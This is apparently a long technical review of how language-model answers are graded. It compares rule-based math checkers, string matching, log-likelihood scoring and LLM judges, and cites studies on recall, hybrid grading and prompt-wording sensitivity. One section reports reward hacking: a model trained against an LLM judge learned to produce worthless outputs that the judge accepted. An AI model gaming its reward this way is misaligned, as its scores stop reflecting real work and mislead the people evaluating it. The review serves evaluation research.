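In every row, a language model agrees with people more than phrase search does, but the size of the advantage varies, and one figure can't describe a grader. WildGuard's score went from 0.61 to 0.93 with no change to the model. The studies used different requests, tested models and mixes of refusals and answers, and only Joad and colleagues dropped the contested responses. Xie and colleagues also counted useless output as refusal, a rule that phrase search cannot apply.

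The choice of tested models matters most when researchers compare them. If one model nearly always begins its refusals with "I'm sorry" and another refuses by changing the subject, phrase search finds most of the first model's refusals but few of the second's. The second model then appears to comply with requests it refused, and it can rank as less safe even if both models refuse equally often.

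## How far can better rules close the gap in mathematics?

Rules do better in mathematics than in most subjects because a program can test whether two expressions are algebraically equal. On standard problem sets, the better checkers accept about 93% of correct answers and almost no wrong ones. They accept far fewer correct answers when those answers contain words, units or lists. Many evaluators therefore apply rules first and have a language-model judge review the answers that the rules reject.

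### How a program tests whether two answers are equal

The checker first has to extract the answer from the output. It then usually parses the answer, simplifies it and compares it with the reference, as *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes. Suppose the reference answer is (1 − p²)/3 and the tested model's solution ends with (−p² + 1)/3.

1. **Extract.** The program finds the final answer, which the task prompt usually tells the model to put in a box.
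2. **Parse.** It converts the answer from LaTeX, the markup in which models write formulas, into a structure that shows which operation applies to which terms.
3. **Simplify.** An algebra program such as SymPy subtracts one expression from the other and simplifies the result.
4. **Compare.** The difference here is zero, so the checker accepts the answer, which exact match would reject.

Many failures happen before the algebraic comparison, when a program extracts or parses the answer. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that extraction rules alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to ten points. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a parsing case in which SymPy failed to match −4ni with −4in. It attributes the failure to the order of the symbols and the upright "i" in the reference. Order makes no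 difference once a program has parsed both expressions as products, so the typeface is the more likely cause.

### Equal answers that look different

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, compiled a catalogue of correct answers that rules reject. They had a DeepSeek model answer more than 250,000 problems four times each and collected 226,000 boxed answers that a widely used checker had rejected. Two language models then regraded these answers, and both accepted 87,000 of them, or 38.5%. When the researchers read 200 of the 87,000, they found only one that was wrong. (The paper's abstract says that over 38% of the model's responses were false negatives, but the figure is a share of the rejections.)

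The catalogue has seven classes and 31 subcategories. These are some of its examples.

| Difference | Reference answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Missing unit | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Interval or inequality | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Order of solutions | (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5) | (9,3), (6,3), (54,5), (9,5) |
| Solutions combined or listed | 1 ± √19 | 1 + √19, 1 − √19 |
| Equivalent expressions | 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 |
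| Wording | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Rounding | 600/7 | 85.71 |

Ordinary language in one of the two answers was the most common cause of false negatives, followed by formatting and then notation.

A programmer could write a rule for almost every row, but some of those rules would be right only for certain questions. Order matters in a point's coordinates but not in a list of solutions. A rule that ignored order everywhere would accept (3,6) for (6,3), and one that ignored units would accept 18.8 radians for 18.8 degrees. The rounding example may not be a false negative, since 85.71 is only close to 600/7 and a question might ask for the exact value. A checker given only the two answers can't settle this, but a judge can read the question.

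Rules that allow for rounding can also accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a September 2026 audit by Xin in which one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger. A tolerance proportional to the size of the reference would have this effect. Such a tolerance does little harm when the answer is a measured length, but it marks wrong counts as correct.

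The same audit shows that a checker's results depend heavily on its settings. Xin rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms and ran four configurations of common checkers on them. The strictest accepted 53.8% and the most flexible 95.2%, and two configurations of the same library gave different verdicts on 49.9%. Readers therefore can't tell which rule a paper used if it names only the library. Some of the gap should be easy to close, because spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of one configuration's failures on the forms it was supposed to handle.

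### Three checkers on the same answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (*From Accuracy to Robustness*, 2025) measured how much the more capable rules help. They drew 1,000 problems from each of four datasets and collected 8,000 responses from several models. GPT-4o labeled each response by comparing it with the reference answer. Two people checked 1,000 labels, including 200 on general science questions, and their average kappa with GPT-4o was 0.93.

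The researchers tested three rule-based checkers on the responses from the strongest model, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The table gives each checker's recall.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

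Precision was about 99% or higher throughout. The paper's headline recall of 86% matches the average for VERL, which mainly compares strings. The other two checkers, which interpret LaTeX, miss about 7% of correct answers, compared with 14% for VERL. Better rules halved the false negatives without adding many false positives. The 7% figure is approximate, because a few mistaken labels from GPT-4o would change it noticeably.

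Recall was lower for stronger models. The Hugging Face checker's recall averaged 0.92 on two DeepSeek reasoning models and was higher on weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to harder problems, which only the stronger models solve and which tend to have more complicated answers. Because the checker rejects a larger share of the stronger models' correct answers, it understates their lead over weaker ones.

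The rules did much worse outside mathematics. On general science questions, the three checkers' recall ranged from 0.35 to 0.58.

### Comparisons that favour the judge

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *General-Reasoner*, report an even larger gap. They built the science dataset that Huang and colleagues used and trained a small judge to grade answers to its questions. The dataset also covers subjects such as finance and mathematics. On 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had accepted, their judge agreed with Gemini 78.7% of the time, while a rule-based checker agreed only 22.2% of the time. In one example, the checker rejected "4.9 N·m" where the reference was "4.9 J", although a joule is a newton metre.

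The comparison favours the judge. Ma and colleagues trained it on Gemini's gradings, so it learned to agree with Gemini, including where Gemini was wrong. Even without such training, a reference made by a language model tends to favour other language models, which may share its errors. The sample also contains only answers that Gemini accepted, so it can't reveal false positives, and a grader that accepted every answer would agree with Gemini 100% of the time.

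Tao and colleagues tested the same judge on different answers, and it did worse than the best set of rules. They collected 750 responses from three models to HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues had chosen because the answers are hard to grade with rules.

| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| VERL's basic checker | 97.5% | 10.1% |
| Math-Verify library | 96.1% | 38.6% |
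| VERL's version of Math-Verify | 100.0% | 68.4% |
| Judge from Ma and colleagues | 89.3% | 49.5% |

The two versions of Math-Verify differ by 30 points in recall, more than the judge differs from either version. This agrees with Xin's finding that settings matter a lot.

Rules also outperformed a language-model judge in another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey. On 500 problems from MATH, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

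### Rules first, then a judge

Applying rules first and a judge only to what they reject, as some evaluators do for short factual answers, suits mathematics well because the rules' acceptances are nearly always right. Let *r* be the rules' recall and *j* the share of wrongly rejected answers that the judge recovers. The recall of this hybrid grader is then

recall = r + (1 − r) × j

With r = 0.93 and j = 0.5, the hybrid's recall is 0.965. A hybrid accepts everything the rules accept and sometimes more, so its recall can't be lower than theirs.

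Adding a judge to a rule-based checker can help even if the judge is a poor grader by itself. Huang and colleagues combined the Hugging Face checker with various judges. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek judge had an average recall of only 0.76 on its own because it overthought simple cases. Combined with the rules, it reached 0.96, about three points above the rules alone, with an average precision of 0.98. A hybrid using the judge from Ma and colleagues reached about 0.99 on both measures.

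Several 2026 benchmarks grade this way. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) checks answers with SymPy first, then sends any that are unresolved or rejected to Claude Opus 5 with a step-by-step reference solution. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) tells its judge to accept an answer if a competent mathematician would. The judge prompt also states that the automatic checker marked the answer incorrect, which could make the judge more likely to reject it.

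The judge adds little when the answers are whole numbers that the rules can extract, as in *KCSAT-ML*, where the two graders almost always agreed. But in *StudyBench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn Olympiad skills from textbooks, most of the score came from the judge. The rules accepted 739 of 6,720 answers from a small Qwen model, and the judge accepted another 1,753. This raised the model's score from 11.0% under the rules alone to 37.1% under the rules and judge together. If all the judge's acceptances were right, the rules had a recall of about 30%, but *StudyBench* assumed they were right without checking them against human labels.

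Some researchers still prefer not to use a judge. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used only a symbolic checker because judges can accept invalid answers. It studied problems that a model fails even though it can solve every tested step separately. These made up 33–48% of the problems, depending on the model. The range fell to 24–37% after the researchers removed problems that a language model had flagged for grading or format errors, so some of the apparent reasoning failures were probably grading errors.

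### Graders as training rewards

Developers also use these graders to train models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, the grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. False negatives can make a problem useless for training, because if the grader marks every attempt wrong, there is no higher-scoring attempt to reinforce. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' training runs, the rules marked every attempt wrong for about 50% of problems, while language models regrading the same attempts did so for only 35%.

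A hybrid grader reduces this waste, but the gains in ability have been modest. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that averaged 55.0% on six mathematics benchmarks with rule-based rewards and 57.3% with hybrid rewards, though the hybrid training took 25.7% longer. Ma and colleagues' judge had 56 points higher agreement with Gemini than the rules did, but it raised a smaller model's mathematics average by only 0.4 points.

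Xu and colleagues trained a small judge, TinyV, to recheck answers that rules had rejected. Using it in training raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 2.6 points for one Qwen model and 2.8 for another, and added only 6% to training time. For the first model, nearly all the gain came from HardVerify-Math, where accuracy rose by ten points. Its average on the other three rose by only about 0.2 points, but the researchers graded those with rules, which may have hidden some improvement.

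Tao and colleagues combined rules with a reward model, a language model trained to give outputs a numerical score. On the hard-to-verify answers, the reward model accepted 91.7% of the correct ones at its most lenient setting, but only 67.7% of the answers it accepted were correct. Their method, HERO, therefore gives a reward near 0 to answers that the rules reject and near 1 to answers that they accept, and uses the reward model only to rank answers within each group. A correct answer that the rules reject still receives little reward, but it can receive slightly more than a worse attempt, so the model being trained can learn from a problem even when the rules reject every attempt.

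HERO's advantage over rules alone was largest when the training problems had answers that rules struggle to check. Tao and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 2,000 such problems, then tested it on four benchmarks with easily checked answers. With rules alone as the reward, the model averaged 47.4%, slightly below the 48.2% it had scored before this training. With HERO, it averaged 56.8%. When the training problems had easily checked answers, the gap was smaller, with HERO at 62.0% and rules alone at 58.3%.

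### Judges that a model learned to exploit

A model trained with a judge as its reward can also learn to produce worthless outputs that the judge accepts, a risk that rules mostly avoid. Huang and colleagues found this with the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek judge, which they had trained further on labeled gradings. That training raised the judge's precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected. But when they used it to train a model, the rewards it gave rose sharply after about 450 steps while GPT-4o's grades for the model's answers fell. The model's best benchmark average was 55.6%, below the 57.3% it reached with the original, less accurate judge.

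Accuracy on a fixed test set didn't predict this because the set contained ordinary answers. Training rewards a model for whatever the judge accepts, so a rare error by the judge can become common once the model finds it. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the harm depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the model can find an error and trigger it repeatedly. A model can also exploit rules that test only part of what the question requires.

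In separate tests, Huang and colleagues found that the original judge also accepted many worthless outputs. They suspect that the model they were training was too weak to discover this weakness. A judge that gives its verdict without first reasoning was more reliable. In a training run with one such judge, its average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout.

*StudyBench* uses only the rules as a training reward and saves the judge for the final score. This gives up a lot of recall, but it keeps the model from learning the judge's weaknesses before the judge grades it.

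## Why can a reworded task prompt make the two graders disagree?

Rewording a task prompt can change the form of a model's answers without changing how many of them are right. String matching is much more sensitive to form than a judge is, so the two graders can agree closely under one wording and poorly under another. Larger changes to a prompt can have the same effect. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, adding examples to the prompt nearly tripled InstructGPT's exact-match score but raised its human-graded score only slightly.

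A reworded task prompt can change the form of the tested model's responses. The model might, for example, write a sentence where it used to write a label. The string matcher then matches fewer of the correct answers, so its recall falls. The judge still accepts the answers that the matcher misses, so the two graders agree less often.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions under two wordings of the same prompt and gets 80 right each time. The judge makes no mistakes. The matcher accepts an answer only if it is correct and in the expected form. Under wording A, 95% of outputs have that form, compared with 30% under wording B. Right and wrong answers are equally likely to have it.

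| | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs in the expected form | 95% | 30% |
| Judge's score | 80% | 80% |
| Matcher's score | 76% | 24% |
| Percent agreement | 96% | 44% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 65.6% | 34.4% |
| Kappa | 0.88 | 0.15 |

The graders disagree only about correct answers in an unexpected form. There are four of these under wording A (5% of 80) and 56 under wording B (70% of 80). If *a* is the share of answers that are correct and *s* is the share of correct answers that have the expected form, then

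matcher's score = a × s

agreement = 1 − a × (1 − s)

kappa = 2s(1 − a) / (1 + s − 2as)

Agreement therefore depends on the model's accuracy as well as the format of its answers. Both graders reject wrong answers regardless of format, so a less accurate model produces fewer answers they can disagree on. Under wording B, the graders would agree on 72% of answers from a model that was right only 40% of the time, compared with 44% for the model in the table. An evaluator who tests a matcher on a weak model's outputs can overestimate how often the matcher will agree with a judge on a stronger model that formats its answers the same way.

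### What the example assumes

In the example, form and correctness are independent, but on harder questions models may both make more mistakes and follow the requested format less closely. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (*BERT-as-a-Judge*, 2026) ran 36 models on 15 benchmarks with a prompt that asked for a closing line beginning "Final answer:". For the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama-3, the extraction rule failed on 5.2% of outputs on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and on 47.4% on the much harder MMLU-Pro.

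A link like this changes the example only slightly. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 95% of answers right and 45% in the expected form, and half are hard, with 65% right and 15% in the expected form. Overall, 80% of answers are still right and 30% are in the expected form, as under wording B. The matcher's score rises from 24% to about 26%, and agreement rises from 44% to about 46%. Even if every output in the expected form were correct, agreement would reach only 50%.

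The link between form and correctness matters more if the evaluator excludes outputs the matcher can't read. When the two are independent, excluding them gives the right score under wording B, because 24 of the 30 readable outputs, or 80%, are correct. With the easy and hard questions above, it gives 87.5%, because the readable outputs come mostly from the easy questions. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* reduces the risk of such a bias by excluding only the multiple-choice answers that its fallback judge also can't resolve. *StemBind* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, counts malformed outputs as wrong, which in the example would leave the whole gap between 80% and 24%.

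The example also assumes that the matcher never accepts a wrong answer, which isn't always true. *ABCD* (2026), a study of bias in multiple-choice tests, chooses an answer at random when every attempt to extract one fails. With ten options per question, doing this would add about seven points to the matcher's score under wording B, and some of those points would come from outputs whose actual answer was wrong.

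Finally, the model's accuracy may change. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, by Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), people labeled answers to questions asked with 12 different prompt templates, and correctness was identical across all 12 for 73% of the questions. But a loss of accuracy can't explain a fall in agreement here, because the two graders agree on wrong answers. If the model's accuracy under wording B dropped from 80% to 75%, agreement would rise from 44% to 47.5%.

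### The right marker with the wrong text after it

An output can contain the line the prompt asked for and still fail to match. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues separated the points that string matching lost because it found no final answer from those it lost when comparing the answer it found. They measured these losses against the verdicts of a Nemotron judge, which agreed with people on 97.5% of 3,212 sampled labels.

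| Model and task | Points lost by string matching | No answer found | Answer found but misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | 30.4 | 29.0 | 1.4 |
| Gemma-3 27B, questions about a passage | 28.7 | 0.0 | 28.7 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | 23.8 | 0.5 | 23.3 |

Gemma-3 almost always wrote the closing "Answer:" line on questions about a passage, but its answers were often too wordy. The matcher for those questions measured word overlap with the reference answer, which extra words reduce. In the plant question, a reworded prompt might leave the "Answer:" line in place but change the answer from "carbon dioxide" to "the gas that plants take in is CO2". A researcher who counts only missing lines would miss this change in form.

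Calling a second grader only when extraction fails therefore leaves many of the errors in place. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small language model to grade outputs, using the Nemotron judge's labels. On multiple-choice questions, string matching alone agreed with the judge 88.8% of the time. Agreement rose to 90.5% when the small model graded only the outputs where extraction failed, and to 97.7% when it graded every output.

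### Eight models and one strict format

Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, tested how a prompt's wording affects the form of a model's output. They gave 4,000 short news items to eight open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each. The models had to classify each item as world news, sports, business, or science and technology, and return the label in JSON, a format of named fields that programs can read. They also had to copy text from the item into two other fields, one for a passage of five to ten words that supported the label and one for a list of three shorter phrases.

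The researchers wrote a base prompt and three paraphrases intended to keep every requirement, and ran each prompt three times. The table shows the percentage of outputs from which a program could extract valid JSON. The second-to-last column shows how often a more lenient extraction found the same label for the base prompt and each paraphrase. The last column shows how often it found the same label across all three runs of the base prompt, which gives a baseline for repeating a prompt unchanged.

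| Model | Base | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 | Same label as base | Same label in all base runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.6 | 31.2 | 97.9 | 30.9 | 94.1–95.4 | 97.7 |
| Llama-3 8B | 94.7 | 14.8 | 27.8 | 96.0 | 82.7–93.9 | 87.8 |
| Olmo-3 7B | 38.2 | 28.9 | 88.6 | 14.1 | 20.4–35.4 | 34.0 |
| Granite-3.3 8B | 97.3 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 84.7 | 91.0–95.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 97.1 | 96.0 | 97.5 | 96.8 | 90.8–92.8 | 95.2 |
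| Falcon3 7B | 96.8 | 95.1 | 98.1 | 97.7 | 95.1–95.7 | 93.8 |
| Hermes-3 8B | 98.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 90.1–96.0 | 97.2 |
| LFM2 8B | 97.4 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 96.1 | 92.9–93.7 | 94.7 |

Qwen's figures are close to the 95% and 30% in the worked example. Chance variation doesn't explain the drop, because all three base runs gave valid JSON for 98.4% of the items. Qwen's labels changed much less, matching the base prompt's labels on 94% to 95% of items. That is a few points below the repeat baseline, so the paraphrases did change a small share of the answers.

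The results for the last four models in the table barely changed, and Granite lost about 13 points under one paraphrase. Olmo was unstable even when the prompt stayed the same, so its label figures are weak evidence about the effect of paraphrasing. One paraphrase more than doubled Olmo's rate of valid JSON, so rewording can improve the format of outputs as well as damage it.

In one example, Qwen correctly labeled a news item about golf's Ryder Cup "Sports" under both the base prompt and paraphrase 1, but under the paraphrase it left out the square brackets around the list of three phrases. A program that reads the label from valid JSON would find nothing, while one that searches the text for a category name would still find the label. How much a formatting change affects string matching therefore depends on the matching rule.

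With the base prompt, 98.6% of Qwen's outputs contained valid JSON, 50.3% met all the requirements for the three fields, and only 13.6% contained nothing but JSON, although the prompt had asked for no other text. No model exceeded 15.2% on the last measure. A matcher that accepted only outputs with nothing but JSON would have rejected most of them even before anyone reworded the prompt.

Maiti and Chowdhury did not use a judge or report how many labels were correct, and two matching labels can both be wrong. Their results therefore support the claim that a prompt's wording affects the form of the output, but they don't measure how much agreement between the graders is lost.

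### Truncated outputs and missing words

The experiment limited each output to 150 tokens (words or parts of words), which could account for some of the broken JSON. The required answer is short enough to fit, but a model that begins with an explanation might reach the limit before closing the JSON. The label is the first field, so the lenient extraction could still find it in the truncated output. Truncation would therefore break the JSON but leave the labels stable, as the researchers observed.

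Truncation didn't cause the missing brackets in Qwen's Ryder Cup answer, but one example can't show whether it affected the thousands of other outputs. Counting the outputs that reached the limit, or repeating the experiment with a higher limit, would show whether it did. The limit may also help explain why so few outputs contained only JSON. Under the base prompt, six of the eight models had JSON-only rates between 12.9% and 15.2%. Because the models come from different developers, these similar rates suggest a common cause in the setup, such as models continuing to write after the JSON until they reached the limit.

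Two of the paraphrases also made the required structure less explicit. The base prompt and paraphrase 2 ask for a "valid JSON object" and describe the three phrases as a "list". Paraphrases 1 and 3, which broke Qwen's output, ask only for JSON and don't use the word "list". The missing brackets are the kind of error one would expect from that omission, although Qwen still failed to follow the instruction to write JSON.

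But missing words can't explain all the failures. Llama-3 did badly under paraphrase 2, which has both expressions, and well under paraphrase 3, which has neither. The models apparently respond to different details of the wording, so a paraphrase may cause failures in one model but not in another.

### How common is the problem?

Other estimates of how often models depart from the requested format vary widely. In *ABCD*, most models followed the intended answer format in about 98% of their MMLU-Pro outputs. At that rate, the two graders in the worked example would agree on 98.4% of outputs from a model that is right 80% of the time. Two DeepSeek models followed the format in only roughly 70% to 80% of their outputs, mainly because of faults such as missing spaces.

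Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, report a far larger problem. They wrote five variants of each of 150 prompts and gave them to five small models, using settings that minimise randomness. When the original prompt asked for a bare label or a single choice, only about 22% of the responses to the variants contained the correct label as a whole word. Many of the others were conversational prose. Task type predicted the failures better than model choice did.

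The paper describes the other 78% as falling outside the set of possible answers. That would mean no model ever chose a valid but wrong label, which is hard to believe, so the 78% probably includes some ordinary mistakes. The variants also preserved the content of each request, but not necessarily every requirement. For example, a reworded prompt can ask the same question without repeating that the answer should be one word.

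No published study appears to have directly measured how paraphrasing the task prompt changes agreement between string matching and a language-model judge. The closest study, *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025), compared ways of extracting answers to multiple-choice questions with human readings of the same outputs. Answers extracted with regular expressions matched the human readings 97.9% of the time when the prompt specified an answer format, 90.7% when it did not, and 84.3% when it asked the model to reason step by step. Agreement fell less when language models extracted the answers.

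This fits the account above, but the prompts were not paraphrases, because they required different things of the tested model. The study also compares each method with people, so it doesn't show how often the two methods agreed. The size of the effect for true paraphrases is therefore an estimate from separate findings about wording, form and recall.

### When the strict grader is right

If the two graders disagree about an answer's form, which one is right depends on what the prompt required and what the evaluator wants to measure. For example, if the question about plants doesn't specify a form, a matcher that rejects "CO2" is wrong.

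Sometimes the graders disagree because the rewording dropped a formatting requirement. If "Finish with a line that begins 'Answer:'" becomes "Make your final answer clear", a model can follow its instructions without writing that line, but a matcher that looks for the line still requires it. The two prompts are then not paraphrases, so comparing their scores doesn't test how the model handles paraphrasing. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues reported no string-matching results for answers they collected without a format instruction, because the rules could not extract those answers reliably.

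The matcher's verdict is the right one when the evaluator wants to test form as well as content. Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, gave mathematics problems to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and required answers in JSON with certain fields. Their main measure counts an output as successful only if the mathematics is correct and the JSON is valid. This suits software that passes a model's output to another program, where a correct answer is useless if the program can't read it.

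That standard reverses the interpretation of the worked example. With wording B, only 24 of the 100 outputs are both correct and in the required form, so the matcher's 24% is the true score. A judge that considers only whether the answer is right accepts 80 outputs, including 56 unusable ones, and its precision falls from 1.00 to 0.30. The judge could be instructed to check the form as well, but it might be too lenient, whereas a program can reliably test whether JSON is valid.

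## Is sensitivity to wording a fault of the model or of the grader?

Both the model and the grader contribute, and how much each contributes depends on which part of the prompt changes. When researchers reword the instructions around a question, the largest swings in score come mostly from graders that can't handle the new form of the answer. Some answers also change from right to wrong or back, especially on hard questions. Rewording the question itself can lower scores even when a language model judges the answers, although some of these rewordings also changed the question's meaning.

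### How models came to look unstable

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing, separators and the labels on answer options. They tried ten layouts on each of 53 tasks and measured the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy. The median gap was 7.5 points, but the gap reached 76 points for LLaMA-2 13B. In one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

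Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instructions instead. GPT-3.5 wrote about 5,000 paraphrases, and people removed those that didn't fit the task. The full study covered 6.5 million instances, 20 models and 39 tasks. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the average accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. The researchers concluded that a test with a single instruction reveals very little about how good a model is or how it ranks.

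Neither study used a language-model judge. Sclar and colleagues mainly used log-likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities a model gives to the allowed answers and ignores the text it would write. They also tried a string-matching rule that accepts an output if it begins with the reference answer. With this rule, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model, so the measured sensitivity depended on the grader. Sclar and colleagues attributed part of the increase to outputs that matched none of the allowed answers. For the Falcon models, accuracy across layouts correlated at 0.93 or higher with the share of outputs that matched any allowed answer, right or wrong.

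Mizrahi and colleagues used exact string matching for some tasks and a benchmark's own script for others. They used Kendall's W to measure how well the model rankings from different instructions agreed. W is 1 when every instruction ranks the models identically and close to 0 when the rankings are unrelated. It ranged from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 tasks from BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but only from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language tasks from a benchmark called LMENTRY. The BIG-bench Hard prompts included an example of the expected output format, which probably made string matching more reliable. This is only a partial explanation for the higher agreement, because the tasks also differed and the researchers ran BIG-bench Hard on only the 11 largest models.

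### The same answers under a judge

Hua and colleagues tested directly whether the grader was responsible for models' apparent sensitivity to wording. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. The models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o wrote the templates by paraphrasing the original prompts. The researchers scored the models with each benchmark's customary method, where one was available, and with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge.

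The contrast was greatest on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Under log-likelihood scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper also says that accuracy under the judge varied by 0.17, but 12 scores with a standard deviation of 0.005 can't be more than about 0.025 apart.)

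Hua and colleagues also ranked the models under each template and calculated Spearman's correlation for every pair of templates. The table gives the average correlations and the share of questions on which people judged one model's answers to be right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12.

| Benchmark | Customary method | Correlation, customary method | Correlation, judge, same models | Correlation, judge, all seven models | Same correctness under all 12 templates |
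|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Log-likelihood | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Log-likelihood | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | Log-likelihood | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | Word overlap | 0.59 | 0.87 | | 66% |
| MATH | Symbolic checker | 0.959 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | None | | | 0.81 | 88% |

The fairest comparison is between the two columns that cover the same models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judge's correlation was only 0.50 for the four open models. It rose to 0.90 when the researchers added the three proprietary models, probably because these are easy to tell apart from the small open ones. With only four models, swapping two neighbouring models in the ranking also lowers Spearman's correlation from 1 to 0.8, so a ranking can look unstable just because the models are about equally good.

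Two further checks support the main result. When GPT-4o mini replaced Gemini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, every model's average accuracy changed by at most a point. Using a judge also reduced the variation for older models, with the standard deviation for Llama-2 7B chat falling from 14.1 points to 1.8. So the stability isn't only due to newer models handling prompts better than those in the earlier studies.

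### What log-likelihood scoring measures

The three largest contrasts in the table involve log-likelihood scoring, not string matching. Before a model writes each token, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. In multiple-choice tests, the scoring program typically looks up the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" at the start of the reply and records the most probable as the model's answer, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

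This works if the model is about to write one of the letters. Suppose instead that it is about to write "The answer is B". The first token is then almost certain to be "The", and the four letters might have probabilities of 0.004, 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001. The program would record "A", although the model would have written the right answer, "B". String matching could find the "B" because it searches the finished sentence, whereas log-likelihood scoring here uses only the letters' probabilities as the first token.

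Hua and colleagues' templates make this kind of failure likely. Five of the 12 multiple-choice templates ask for a phrase such as "I have chosen option [choice]", which doesn't begin with the option's label. Four of the 12 label the options with numbers instead of letters. The templates ask for different forms of answer, so they are not strict paraphrases. Gemma-2's lowest score was 25%, which is what guessing among four options would give, whereas the judge marked about 90% of its answers correct. Under the template that produced the 25% score, the probabilities were apparently almost unrelated to the model's choice.

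Other researchers have found the same mismatch. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, cautioned against relying on first-token probabilities because models may start with a word like "Sure" or refuse to answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes a subtler failure where a reply begins "A possible answer could be C" and the scorer counts the article "A" as the chosen option.

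The failure is easy to miss because the method always returns a score. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly. The allowed replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, but the models often began by answering the multiple-choice question. In one example from Qwen3-4B, the five numbers had a combined probability of about 5 in a trillion, and the scorer still produced a forecast from them. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, the forecasts were no better than chance at predicting whether a reader would be right.

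The forecasts became somewhat informative when the researchers started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", so that a number came next. They also recommend adding up the probabilities of the allowed answers. A very low total is a sign that the model is about to write something else, and an evaluator can check the total without knowing any correct answers.

Log-likelihood scoring isn't always the less stable method. It gave smaller spreads than string matching in the study by Sclar and colleagues, whose prompts contained worked examples and ended where the answer should go. An allowed answer is a natural next token after such a prompt. Hua and colleagues' multiple-choice prompts had no examples.

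Vague prompts are another cause of instability. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, compared ten minimal prompts with ten explicit ones that stated the task and the possible labels. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20–30% on average across the minimal prompts and by 2–3% across the explicit ones. Explicit prompts didn't always help, and on a news-classification task they lowered accuracy under log-likelihood scoring. But when a prompt doesn't say what to do, it is hard to blame either the model or the grader for a change in the output.

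### Where text rules faced the judge directly

Only two of Hua and colleagues' benchmarks compare a judge with a rule applied to the model's text, and they gave different results. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the rule measured word overlap with the reference answer. It gives "Fifty years" half credit when the reference is "50 years". Rankings were more stable under the judge, with a correlation of 0.87 against 0.59. (The paper's text gives 0.40 for word overlap, but its table gives 0.59.)

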